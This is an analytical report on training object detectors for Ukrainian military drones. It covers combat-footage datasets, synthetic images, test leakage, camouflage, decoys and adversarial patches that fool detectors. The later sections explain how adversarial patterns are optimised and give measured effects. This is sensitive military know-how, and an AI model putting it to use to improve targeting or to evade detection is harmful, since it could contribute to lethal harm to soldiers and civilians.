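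Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a system trained on this collection detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 per cent figure is a measure of recall and depends on how the ministry counted missed targets. The ministry gives no precision or false-alarm rate. DELTA analyses these streams away from the drone, so a model small enough for a drone's own computer may detect fewer targets.

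Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs under licence, after checks on their owners and any ties to Russia. A cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets the terms. Britain became the first foreign partner in August, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Companies train their models in a secure environment and can't download the images, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect soldiers still fighting. Fakti.bg, citing The New York Times, reports that the platform has about 30 Ukrainian users and that access is free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. Denmark has also signed an access agreement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

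Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, runs on software from the US company Palantir and concentrates on aerial targets, especially Shahed attack drones. It offers visible and thermal images from different weather, times of day and sensors. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). The images are much more useful for training interceptor drones, which see their targets against the sky, than for training drones that look for vehicles on the ground.

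Private companies offer combat video alongside these state platforms. RBC-Ukraine reports that the US company Enabled Intelligence provides video from the Ukrainian front to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, but does not disclose exactly who supplies it.

The European Union is building its own image collection through the STORE project (Shared Database for Optronics Image Recognition and Evaluation). The European Commission's *STORE Factsheet EDF22* (2023) lists a budget of about 23.3 million euros over 36 months, with the French company Thales as coordinator. The partners stage and film the scenes themselves. After a first recording campaign in Fontevraud, France, they completed a second by May 2025, according to EDR Magazine's *Hensoldt relies on AI-based image evaluation as part of EDF STORE* (2025). The images, which Liezenga and colleagues used to test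 civilian-trained detectors, include Nordic snow and milder weather with some rain, but no combat.

### Where combat footage falls short

Some classes are rare. A training set might contain 60,000 trucks, 30,000 soldiers, 9,700 tanks and 300 air defence launchers. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, so missing every launcher would raise that error only slightly. Developers can show the launcher images more often, but if the 300 images show only five different launchers, the model will memorise those five. The number of different vehicles, places and days therefore matters more than the number of frames, and it cannot be worked out from the published sizes of these collections.

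Civilians are probably rare in the data as well. The ministry's list of targets in Avengers Labs has no class for civilian vehicles or people. They may appear in the background of some frames, but a detector trained on few images of civilian vans has little basis for distinguishing them from military trucks. A test set with few vans would not reveal the problem.

Footage of attacks that crews broke off would be especially useful for training. It shows the wreck, decoy or civilian car that fooled a person at first, but there is no hit to record, so an archive organised around targets can easily lose it. CSIS puts the success rate of attack drones without autonomous navigation at around 10 to 20 per cent, so failed attacks should be common in any representative archive.

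Footage from attack drones also differs from a searching drone's footage. When a drone flies at a 7-metre vehicle from 500 metres away, with the camera from the earlier examples, the vehicle is more than 32 pixels long in 42 per cent of the frames and stays near the centre of the picture. In footage from a drone searching at 500 metres, the vehicle is 13 pixels long and can be anywhere in the frame. Reconnaissance video fills part of this gap, but if analysts choose frames for labelling the way VEZHA ranks live streams, the training set will contain too little empty ground. Most of a searching drone's footage shows empty ground, where any bush can cause a false alarm.

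The video is compressed for radio transmission and storage. Dmitriev's figures imply about 6 megabits per second, if the hours and terabytes accumulated evenly, while uncompressed full-HD video needs about 1,500. Compression discards fine detail in blocks of pixels, and the vehicle at 500 metres, only 13 by 5 pixels, can fit within one or two blocks and be lost. The onboard detector receives uncompressed images straight from the camera. It has therefore been trained on images with compression flaws that its in-flight images lack, and it has not learned to use the extra detail in those in-flight images.

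Analysts label combat footage after the event and usually cannot inspect the object. If the crew mistook a decoy for a tank, the label may repeat the mistake. Later frames can also reveal what an object was, for example when its ammunition explodes, so the label then contains information missing from the earlier frames. Staged recordings avoid these problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes the US Army's collection of 600,000 visible and mid-wave infrared images, which includes ground truth, weather data and the temperature difference between each target and its background. Only researchers in NATO countries can use it.

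Secrecy makes errors harder to find. A developer who can't browse the images may notice that a model misses trucks but not that half of the trucks are unlabeled. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests. Developers told Euromaidan Press that even inside Ukraine, the data is often scattered across units and databases and varies greatly in quality.

Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures to their vehicles, and CEPA's *Ukraine's world-beating combat library opens for business* warns that a model trained on older images may no longer recognise such a tank as a tank. It describes innovation at the front as taking months or sometimes weeks. The delay that protects soldiers therefore also makes outside developers the last to see the newest modifications.

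### Making images instead of filming them

3D simulation places a computer model of a vehicle in a scene and renders it from any chosen angle and distance. The program sets the vehicle's position, so it can draw the bounding boxes without a human labeller. In the TNO study *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) rendered 3D models of 15 types of vehicle, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks and the Boxer and BTR-80 personnel carriers. They placed the models against panoramic backgrounds and varied the distance, rotation, surface texture and equipment.

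Domain randomisation varies colours, lighting and backgrounds far beyond what is realistic, so the detector can't rely on any particular look and has to learn the shape. A real photograph then becomes one more variation. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) tested synthetic images for detecting warehouse pallets. Of the purely synthetic sets, randomly generated images worked best when the test images came from an unfamiliar setting. But on test images that resembled the real training data, detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images could at best outperform one trained on only 160 real images, a tenth of the real set.

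Diffusion models can generate new pictures from a text prompt as well as sharpen blurred frames. General models are trained on few military images, so Fokkinga and colleagues adapted one, FLUX.1, to each type of vehicle by training a small set of extra weights on 8 or 24 real photographs. They then generated 150 images per type and used another model to draw the bounding boxes. The pictures looked realistic but often did not match the viewpoint in the prompt. When the prompt described a Boxer seen at an angle and half hidden behind boulders, the images did not reliably show the angle or the boulders hiding the vehicle, and many showed it from the front or slightly to one side. The researchers corrected this with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated picture follow an outline, which they took from the 3D models.

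Conversion turns visible images into infrared ones with a network trained on examples of both. It can supply large numbers of images cheaply, but a visible photograph does not record temperature. In the worked crossover case, the parked vehicle went from looking warmer than the ground to looking colder within one evening, while its paint stayed the same. The network cannot tell from the photograph which version is correct, and will tend towards whatever was most common in its training examples. A physical simulation can calculate the temperature if someone specifies the weather, the sunshine and how long the engine has been off.

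### Real, synthetic and mixed training sets

Fokkinga and colleagues trained the RF-DETR detector on different combinations of images and tested it on 449 real photographs. The table gives mAP@0.5 in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Both columns use the same 2,250 rendered images, but the diffusion models differ between columns because they were trained on the same 8 or 24 photographs per class as the detector.

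| Training images | 8 real photographs per class | 24 real photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Diffusion only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Diffusion with outlines only | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real + diffusion | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real + diffusion with outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real + rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real + rendered + diffusion with outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

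Training on 2,250 rendered images alone gave a far lower score than training on 120 real photographs (8 for each of 15 classes). Adding the rendered images to those photographs raised the score by 15 points. The best mixture with 8 photographs per class scored about as well as 24 photographs per class alone, so thousands of synthetic images replaced 240 real ones. That is very useful for a rare vehicle but hardly worthwhile for a common one. With 24 photographs per class, synthetic images added at most about 6 points, and the benefit of adding outlines was within the variation between runs.

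Results from other fields also show that a small share of real images improves training on synthetic data. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), which includes a weld inspection task, image classifiers needed about 40 per cent fewer real images in two cases, but accuracy fell by 1.8 and 2.8 per cent. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a less favourable comparison, in which classifiers trained on generated images consistently did worse than classifiers trained on real images selected from the generator's own training collection. If suitable real images exist, finding them can be better than generating new ones.

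The proportion of real to synthetic images and the order of training also matter. If a developer pools 8 real and 150 synthetic images, the real ones make up 5 per cent of the training. Fokkinga and colleagues repeated the real photographs until each source contributed equally, so the detector met each real photograph about 19 times as often as each synthetic image. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) also uses an equal mix and finds that adding more synthetic images at that ratio keeps improving the detector. Developers can also train on synthetic images first and then on real ones. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that an earlier comparison favoured this order, but that most such experiments use one dataset and one network, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

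### The remaining gap

The TNO figures suggest that the gap between synthetic and real images has two parts, appearance and range of viewpoints. The rendered images had accurate shapes and a wide range of viewpoints but looked artificial, while the diffusion images looked real but covered a narrow range. Adding either kind to training data that already included the other improved the detector, which suggests that each supplied something the other lacked.

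The study leaves the gap for drones largely unmeasured. Its photographs came from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, which makes them easy to find but hard to identify by type. A drone at 500 metres has the opposite problem. Scores under the strict IoU requirements were only 2.4 to 6.6 points lower than under the lenient one, so most of the gain came from better classification. Diffusion models also tend to produce close frontal views, which match photographs on the web but would not match those from a camera looking down. Fokkinga and colleagues also warn that the outlines covered only the vehicle, which made it differ in sharpness from its background. This did no harm with large objects, but with small or distant ones a detector might learn the mismatch instead of the vehicle.

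Images of real combat contain details that a simulation includes only if its designer thinks of them, such as burnt grass, half-collapsed nets, a turret without its hatch or interference on the radio link. Simulation has an advantage when equipment changes, because a designer can add a cage to a 3D tank model before anyone has collected many photographs of real tanks with cages.

### When the test set resembles the training set

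Test leakage, in which information from the test images reaches the model during training, happens easily with video. If a drone filming 30 frames per second flies at 30 metres per second towards a vehicle 300 metres away, it moves one metre between frames, and the vehicle looks a third of one per cent larger in the next frame. If a developer randomly assigns 80 per cent of the frames to training and the rest to testing, 96 per cent of the test frames from the middle of a video have a training frame directly before or after them. The detector can then score well by memorising that vehicle in that field. Labelling only one frame per second helps little, because the field, the light and the vehicle remain the same.

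In the infrared tests on the US Army collection, the modified YOLOv5 scored almost perfectly on frames from recordings it had trained on, but its score fell by more than half at a distance it had not trained on.

A sound test holds back whole flights, places and periods instead of single frames. The Avengers validation set partly meets this standard, since its content does not overlap with the training set and includes changed paint and nets. How well it guards against leakage depends on whether "overlap" refers to frames or to flights. The strictest test uses footage up to a certain date for training and footage from later months for testing, which also measures how quickly changes to equipment make the model obsolete. Developers should also use the final test set only once. If they try fifty models on it and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Fokkinga and colleagues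 avoided this by choosing the best version of each model on 150 validation photographs and testing it on different ones.

Leakage could also come from pretrained models. FLUX.1 and the backbone of RF-DETR were trained on very large image collections, which may have included some of the TNO test photographs because those came from the web. That would raise the scores of every detector in the comparison but have less effect on the differences between them.

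Leakage also affects how to read makers' claims. Fakti.bg reports that the head of a company using Avengers Labs said its model's rate of false signals was below 5 per cent during training. 24 Kanal's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* presents the same figure as a threshold that models reach on the platform. A rate measured during training is weak evidence of how a model will perform on footage from a new sector of the front. The thermal detectors' low share of wrong reports on familiar data did not carry over to other datasets.

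## Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage, such as a net over a tank, causes a detector to miss real targets, which lowers its recall, while decoys, such as inflatable tanks, cause it to report false ones, which lowers its precision. If an army uses both, no single confidence threshold corrects both errors, because a low threshold accepts the decoys and a high one misses the hidden tanks.

### What a cover takes away

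Branches, hay or moss on a vehicle break up its outline, hide the parts that distinguish one type from another, such as the barrel or the wheels, and match the colour of nearby plants. A net covers the gaps between turret, barrel and hull, so their edges blur into one shape. Multispectral covers are designed to also reduce the vehicle's heat and radar signatures. In a photograph, they mostly change the surface texture and leave the outline recognisable.

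A cover also lowers contrast. The tank in the fog example had a brightness of 0.2 against a field of 0.3, a gap of about 25 levels on a camera with 256. A net with a brightness of 0.28 cuts the gap to 5 levels. Fog with a visibility of 1 kilometre cuts it by the same amount at about 410 metres, but the fog's effect weakens as the drone approaches, while the net's brightness stays the same at every range. The target does fill more pixels as the drone gets closer, which may reveal folds in the net or a straight edge underneath. Covers do not hide movement, and fresh tracks can reveal where a well-hidden vehicle is.

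Concealment can also work by copying something harmless. Russian forces use fake trees made of plastic mesh, foam and paint to hide communications antennas, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake trees to hide communications antennas* (2026). A detector fooled by a fake tree misses the antenna. If a military truck has a civilian-looking cover, the detector may still correctly report "truck", but a person or the software may then wrongly judge the truck to be civilian.

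### How much accuracy camouflage costs

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncovered military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and tested it on web photographs of real camouflaged ones. Its strict mAP fell from 86.6 per cent on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 per cent on camouflaged ones.

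The researchers then tried to close the gap without training the detector on any real camouflage. They used two diffusion models for editing images, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add foliage, nets or multispectral covers to the training photographs from text prompts. For comparison, they also covered 20 to 40 per cent of each image with plain black bars. A mix of 25 per cent altered and 75 per cent original images worked best overall. The table gives strict mAP in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

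| Training images | Uncovered vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited by Flux.2 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited by Qwen, adapted to real camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
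| 50% edited by Qwen, adapted to real camouflage | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Training on Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, and scores on uncovered vehicles stayed about the same. Training on black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, recovered 5.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on partly hidden vehicles, regardless of what covered them. Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen's edits outscored the black bars by 15.6 points.

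Multispectral covers lowered the untreated detector's score least, but training on images edited from text prompts lowered that score further. Stein and colleagues think the editing models had been trained on few pictures of such covers. They adapted Qwen with 14 pairs of images, each a real photograph of a covered vehicle and a copy with the cover digitally removed. The multispectral score then rose to 76.5 per cent, within run-to-run variation of the original 75.4. With half of the training images edited, it reached 79.8, but the score over all camouflage dropped to 64.9 because the detector got worse at recognising vehicles under other kinds of cover. Training only on edited images gave even lower scores. With Flux.2's edits, the detector scored 30.0 per cent on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncovered ones, because it learned flaws that real photographs do not have.

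The test covers fewer types than its 15 classes suggest. Stein and colleagues found camouflaged photographs of only seven types (303 images) and photographs of multispectral covers on only four (69 images). The smaller number of types may explain part of the milder drop in scores for multispectral covers. Under the usual scoring rules, a type with no real examples in the test set gets no score, so mistaking a Leopard 2 for a T-90 lowers the overall score less when the set has no T-90s. Ordinary photographs also cannot show how well a multispectral cover hides heat or radar reflections.

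For drones, the viewpoint is the larger problem. The photographs are mostly close-ups from the ground that show the vehicle plainly. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart, since six of the seven share a turret, barrel, hull and tracks. Most of the 30-point fall therefore probably came from vehicles that the detector found but assigned the wrong type. From a drone 500 metres away, a vehicle covers only 13 by 5 pixels, and the detector may miss it entirely. If a drone only needs to detect vehicles, not identify their type, its accuracy could fall less than the study suggests at close range and more at a distance. The researchers tested only one detector, MM GroundingDINO, and warn that the gains from edited images may not carry over to other designs.

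### Decoys and the cues they copy

A decoy needs to copy only the cues that the other side's sensors detect. The table lists common kinds. The right-hand column is based on how each kind is built, and individual models vary.

| Decoy | Cues it copies | Cues it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable vehicle or aircraft | Outline, size, colour | Metal texture, heat, movement, tracks |
| Inflatable with a heater or radar reflector | Outline, plus a warm spot or a radar echo | The full heat pattern of engine, wheels and hull; movement |
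| Wooden replica | Outline, hard edges | Engine heat, movement |
| Heated shelter | Warmth that suggests equipment inside | A visible vehicle |
| Damaged real vehicle | Outline, metal texture, heating by the sun, sometimes tracks | Engine heat, movement |
| Mannequins and mock guns on a pickup | Human outline, uniform, a real vehicle | Body heat, movement |
| Unarmed decoy drone | Radar echo, movement | A warhead |

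A market for inflatable decoys has grown during the war in Ukraine. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* and El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) both summarise an investigation by The Telegraph into Chinese suppliers. One supplier, Gauss, sells replicas of aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and missile launchers, with some of the aircraft priced at a few hundred dollars. Gauss claims that some of its models imitate heat and radio signatures and that its shelters give off heat as if they held equipment. The Telegraph also found that Russia imported 121.8 million dollars of goods from China in the customs category that covers such replicas, but the category includes camping and sports goods, so the figure does not show how many decoys Russia bought. Ukraine makes replicas too, from wood and other cheap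 materials. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet, cites Forces News for the claim that many inflatables have built-in heat sources and take only minutes to set up.

Decoys are attractive partly because they are cheap. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) judges a decoy partly by whether the opponent spends more engaging it than it cost. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest. His main example is Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, which carry a Luneburg lens, a device that returns a strong radar echo. They cost under 10,000 dollars each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million. The cost gap is smaller for decoys on the ground. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine uses to attack trucks behind the front, costs 6,000 dollars.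 If a replica costs 300 dollars, its owner breaks even when one replica in twenty draws a Hornet.

Damaged vehicles are harder to identify as decoys than inflatables because they are real vehicles. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* relays an account from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade that Russian soldiers disguised a damaged tank as the one that had fired on Ukrainian positions and kept the working tank in a better-hidden shelter nearby. The brigade also found a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, standing in the open near real weapons. After Russian artillery fires, drone crews search for the source and may find the dummy first. A detector would be vulnerable to the same trick, because an uncovered dummy with a clean outline may well score higher than the real launcher under a net.

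Some recent dummies seem intended to deceive software. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, which relays a report by The Moscow Times, describes roadside pickups carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. They imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones, probably to distract drones that use machine vision. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds that the vehicles no longer run. UNN says there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

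The field reports also cannot show how often decoys work, because they describe only decoys that someone recognised. If a decoy fools both the drone and the crew watching its video, the crew will probably record a destroyed launcher. None of the reports includes a count of the decoys that drones struck.

### Claims that software can tell the difference

Ukraine's defence ministry says that its mid-range attack drones can tell real targets from decoys. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the onboard algorithm compares an object's geometry, surface characteristics and engine heat. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press) gives the same account, with "surface texture" as the second cue. The ministry publishes no error rate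 and does not describe a test.

Geometry exposes a badly shaped dummy only if the error covers enough pixels. On the daylight camera from the earlier examples, a barrel 20 centimetres too thick differs from the real one by one pixel at 192 metres, or at 64 metres after the frame is shrunk to 640 pixels. Texture is visible only at closer range. A seam 5 centimetres wide covers one pixel at 48 metres, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second reaches the target 1.6 seconds later.

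Heat can distinguish a vehicle with its engine running from an unheated inflatable. However, a real launcher that has stood all night with its engine off lacks this heat, and a heater can add it to a dummy. A more reliable check would look for the right pattern of warm engine, wheels and exhaust. On a thermal camera 384 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, an engine deck 1.5 metres across spans three pixels at 200 metres, enough to show a warm spot but hardly a pattern. The check also requires a thermal camera, and Konyk mentions optical cameras but does not specify a thermal one.

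Independent tests do not settle how reliably these systems handle decoys, because they leave decoys out. The descriptions of STORE, the US Army's infrared collection, and TNO's photographs list no decoys among their targets. Maurin saw Russian soldiers at Pokrovsk react to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

A useful test would film real equipment and dummies of the same type at the same distances, with engines hot and cold, and report both the share of dummies the software accepts and the share of real targets it rejects. Suppose an area contains 40 real launchers and 60 dummies, and the software wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the dummies and rejects 20 per cent of the launchers. It would pass 32 launchers and 12 dummies, so 27 per cent of the attacks would go to dummies, compared with 60 per cent if the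 drones attacked everything. If the opponent sets out 240 dummies instead, the same software passes 48 of them, and the share returns to 60 per cent. In both cases, eight real launchers escape because the software mistakes them for dummies. Software that rejects dummies therefore also lets the opponent hide real equipment by making it resemble a known dummy.

### Why the detector needs retraining

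A detector learns whatever separates dummies from real equipment in its training images, which may be the shine of one maker's plastic or the absence of tracks on the ground. When the maker changes the material or soldiers add tracks, that cue disappears. Maurin expects a new decoy to have a "window of first exposure", after which a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. Someone must first confirm those examples, by flying close enough to see that the decoy is fake or by watching what happens when a drone hits it.

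Painted camouflage can change quickly. In 2026 Russian forces began to cover trucks in bold black and white stripes. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make vehicles look unlike the images the classifier learned from. He says developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain it, and the owners could then change the pattern. Radio Tavisupleba's *ზებრას შეფერილობის სატვირთო მანქანები*, a report by the Georgian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes a truck on which wavy lines had already replaced the straight stripes seen in earlier photographs. Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, told the broadcaster that Ukraine adapts constantly but gave no details. Estimates of how such paint affects a drone's hit rate therefore still rest on expert judgement. Patterns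 computed to fool a particular model are a separate matter.

Small models make each round faster, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer to train them on small datasets so that the companies can update them quickly. Edited images could supply some of the volume that Humphreys describes, since Stein and colleagues made 1,080 of them from 360 photographs. But their multispectral result shows that new types of cover are harder to handle, because an editing model needs real examples of a cover that was not in its training data, and adding many images of that cover made the detector worse on foliage and nets.

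If developers label pictures of decoys as background in the training data, training lowers the score for anything shaped like a launcher, including real launchers too far away to distinguish from decoys. A separate "decoy" class gives the two different labels, but at 13 pixels the image contains little detail to tell them apart.

Retraining detectors to recognise repainted vehicles also increases the risk to civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told Radio Tavisupleba that forest green and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, are clear visual cues for an algorithm. A detector trained to recognise trucks in any paint has to stop relying on such cues, even though civilian trucks use the same roads. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to start recognising school buses as well.

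## Patterns designed to fool a detector

Stripes on a truck make it look unlike the training images of almost any detector, whereas an adversarial pattern targets a particular model. A computer searches for a design that makes that model miss or misclassify an object, and someone then prints the design and attaches it to a vehicle or wears it.

### How the search works

A neural detector is a long chain of simple calculations, so software can work out how its score for a target would change if any one pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The search adjusts the pattern's pixels in the directions that lower the score and repeats this many times. In one line, it looks for

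δ* = argmin over δ of { E[S(x, θ, δ)] + λ·R(δ) }

The pattern is δ, and δ* is the best one the search finds. A photograph of a target is x, and θ is one set of conditions, such as the angle, distance, lighting and printing errors. S is the detector's score for the target with the pattern on it, and E averages that score over many photographs and conditions. R is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

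Averaging over conditions lets a pattern survive printing, but it also makes the pattern weaker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) placed decals 2 metres wide on the roofs of simulated vehicles seen from above. They tested the decals against SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, the model failed on all 24. A single pattern meant to work on every vehicle, height and position made the model fail in 58 per cent of cases, or 42 per cent when the pattern also had to be printable. Success with a pattern made for one image is therefore weak evidence that the pattern would work in other conditions.

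### Printed patches on cars

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, showing that a small area of an image can dominate a classifier's output regardless of the rest of the image. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that hid a person from a detector in ground-level views.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches outdoors by filming three cars from above. The cameras were about 40 metres up on a building and 60 metres up on a drone, according to Woo and Lee (2026) in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. A sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, or strips of paper laid around the car, lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average score by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car and the light.

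A drone may still report a car whose score has dropped. In one of the middling results, the score fell to 34 per cent of its original value. A car that had scored 0.90 would then score 0.31, still above a threshold of 0.25. The field test also included no cars with a random pattern, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of covering the roof.

Woo and Lee's digital test shows how large that second effect can be. Their physical results repeat the 2021 measurements, but they also pasted patches into overhead images. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 56.2 per cent without patches to 20.0 with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0 with the computed one. The random pattern alone therefore caused 36 of the 50 points lost.

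The strips around the car lowered scores more than the roof sheet in the digital test but less in the field. On the white car in sunlight, the strips cut the score by 25 per cent and the roof sheet by more than 70 per cent. Strips on the ground are easy to misplace and do not move with the car.

### Roof decals against newer detectors

Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size. Their 2,534 simulated images show a box truck and two pickups from heights of 19 to 63 metres, at angles of 0 to 70 degrees from vertical. When the vehicles had no decal, RetinaNet, one of four detectors tested, found 90 per cent of them with a confidence of at least 0.5. For each detector, the table gives the percentage of vehicles found without a decal that it missed when one was added.

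| Detector | Ordinary decal | Computed decal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 |

With only the colours the team's printer could reproduce, the difference shrank to between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The search had full access to RetinaNet, so lack of knowledge about the model cannot explain the weak result there. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable. For one of them, DeepLabv3, the share of vehicles missed was 60 points higher with the computed decal than with the ordinary one.

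The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 usable pairs of photographs, both with and without the decal. With so few pairs, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, which is about what the simulation predicted.

Other recent physical tests are similarly small. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses 1:24 scale model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a printed car 18 centimetres long in front of a projected aerial photograph. According to the paper, there were too few images for a reliable AP.

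### Clothing against drones

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed a pattern for a shirt and trousers, using a penalty to pull its colours towards military greens, yellows and greys. They first tested it digitally on images of people in varied poses. They counted a person as missed if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the real one. The table gives miss rates in per cent for two versions of the pattern, one computed against Faster R-CNN and one against YOLOv8.

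| Detector | Pattern from Faster R-CNN | Pattern from YOLOv8 | Weakest earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0 | 53.7 | 2.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| RetinaNet | 89.7 | 58.0 | 5.5 |
| FCOS | 95.6 | 68.5 | 4.1 |
| SSD | 78.4 | 57.1 | 24.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 24.6 | 3.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 11.4 |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3 | 13.6 | 0.1 |

Yan and colleagues give no miss rates for plain clothes, but the last column gives a rough upper limit. It shows the lowest miss rate that any of four older patterns produced on the same detector, and people in plain clothes should be no harder to detect than people wearing the least effective pattern. If so, YOLOv9 finds almost everyone in plain clothes, while SSD may miss up to a quarter of them.

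In the physical test, a drone filmed one person wearing the printed clothes outdoors. Yan and colleagues conclude that the pattern kept working as the pose, angle and distance changed. However, they publish the miss rates only as a chart, don't give the drone's height or distance, and include no flight with plain clothes for comparison. They also counted every frame without a detection as a success, including any in which the person was too small to detect.

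*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised sea drones filmed from the shore, counts a miss as the patch's success only if the detector had found the same craft without the patch. This avoids crediting the patch with misses that would have happened anyway. The detectors found undisguised craft 91 to 96 per cent of the time.

### What weakens a pattern

A pattern must span enough pixels for the camera to record its design. On the daylight camera from the earlier examples, a 2-metre decal spans 19 pixels at 100 metres, or 6 after the frame is shrunk to 640 pixels. At 500 metres it spans fewer than 4 pixels, or just over 1 after resizing, so the camera records only its average colour. In the roof-decal simulation, the computed decal defeated SegFormer-B0 on 69 per cent of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres and on 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. A drone attacking at 30 metres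 per second covers the distance between those two bands in about a second.

Blur removes detail in the same way. The 17-pixel smear from a one-degree turn is almost as wide as the decal appears at 100 metres. Blurring the decal helps the drone only if the vehicle itself remains recognisable.

Viewing angle matters as much as distance. SegFormer-B0 failed on 29 per cent of vehicles seen within 10 degrees of vertical and on none seen more than 60 degrees from vertical, where a flat roof decal looks like a thin strip. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their clothing pattern for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so a drone 100 metres away would be at most 31 metres up. Their results give little evidence of how well the pattern would work against a drone diving steeply.

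A pattern can also lose most of its effect on a model its designer did not use. The clothing pattern computed against YOLOv8 made that detector miss 67 per cent of people, but YOLOv9 missed only 14 per cent. Model family names are a poor guide to whether a pattern will work on another model. The pattern computed against Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design, worked about as well on YOLOv8 as the pattern computed for YOLOv8.

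Printed colours barely change a thermal image, since most paints and fabrics have similar emissivities. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* relays the same point about striped trucks from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Differences in emissivity do show up in a thermal image, however, and *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch that exploits them.

### What keeps patterns a threat

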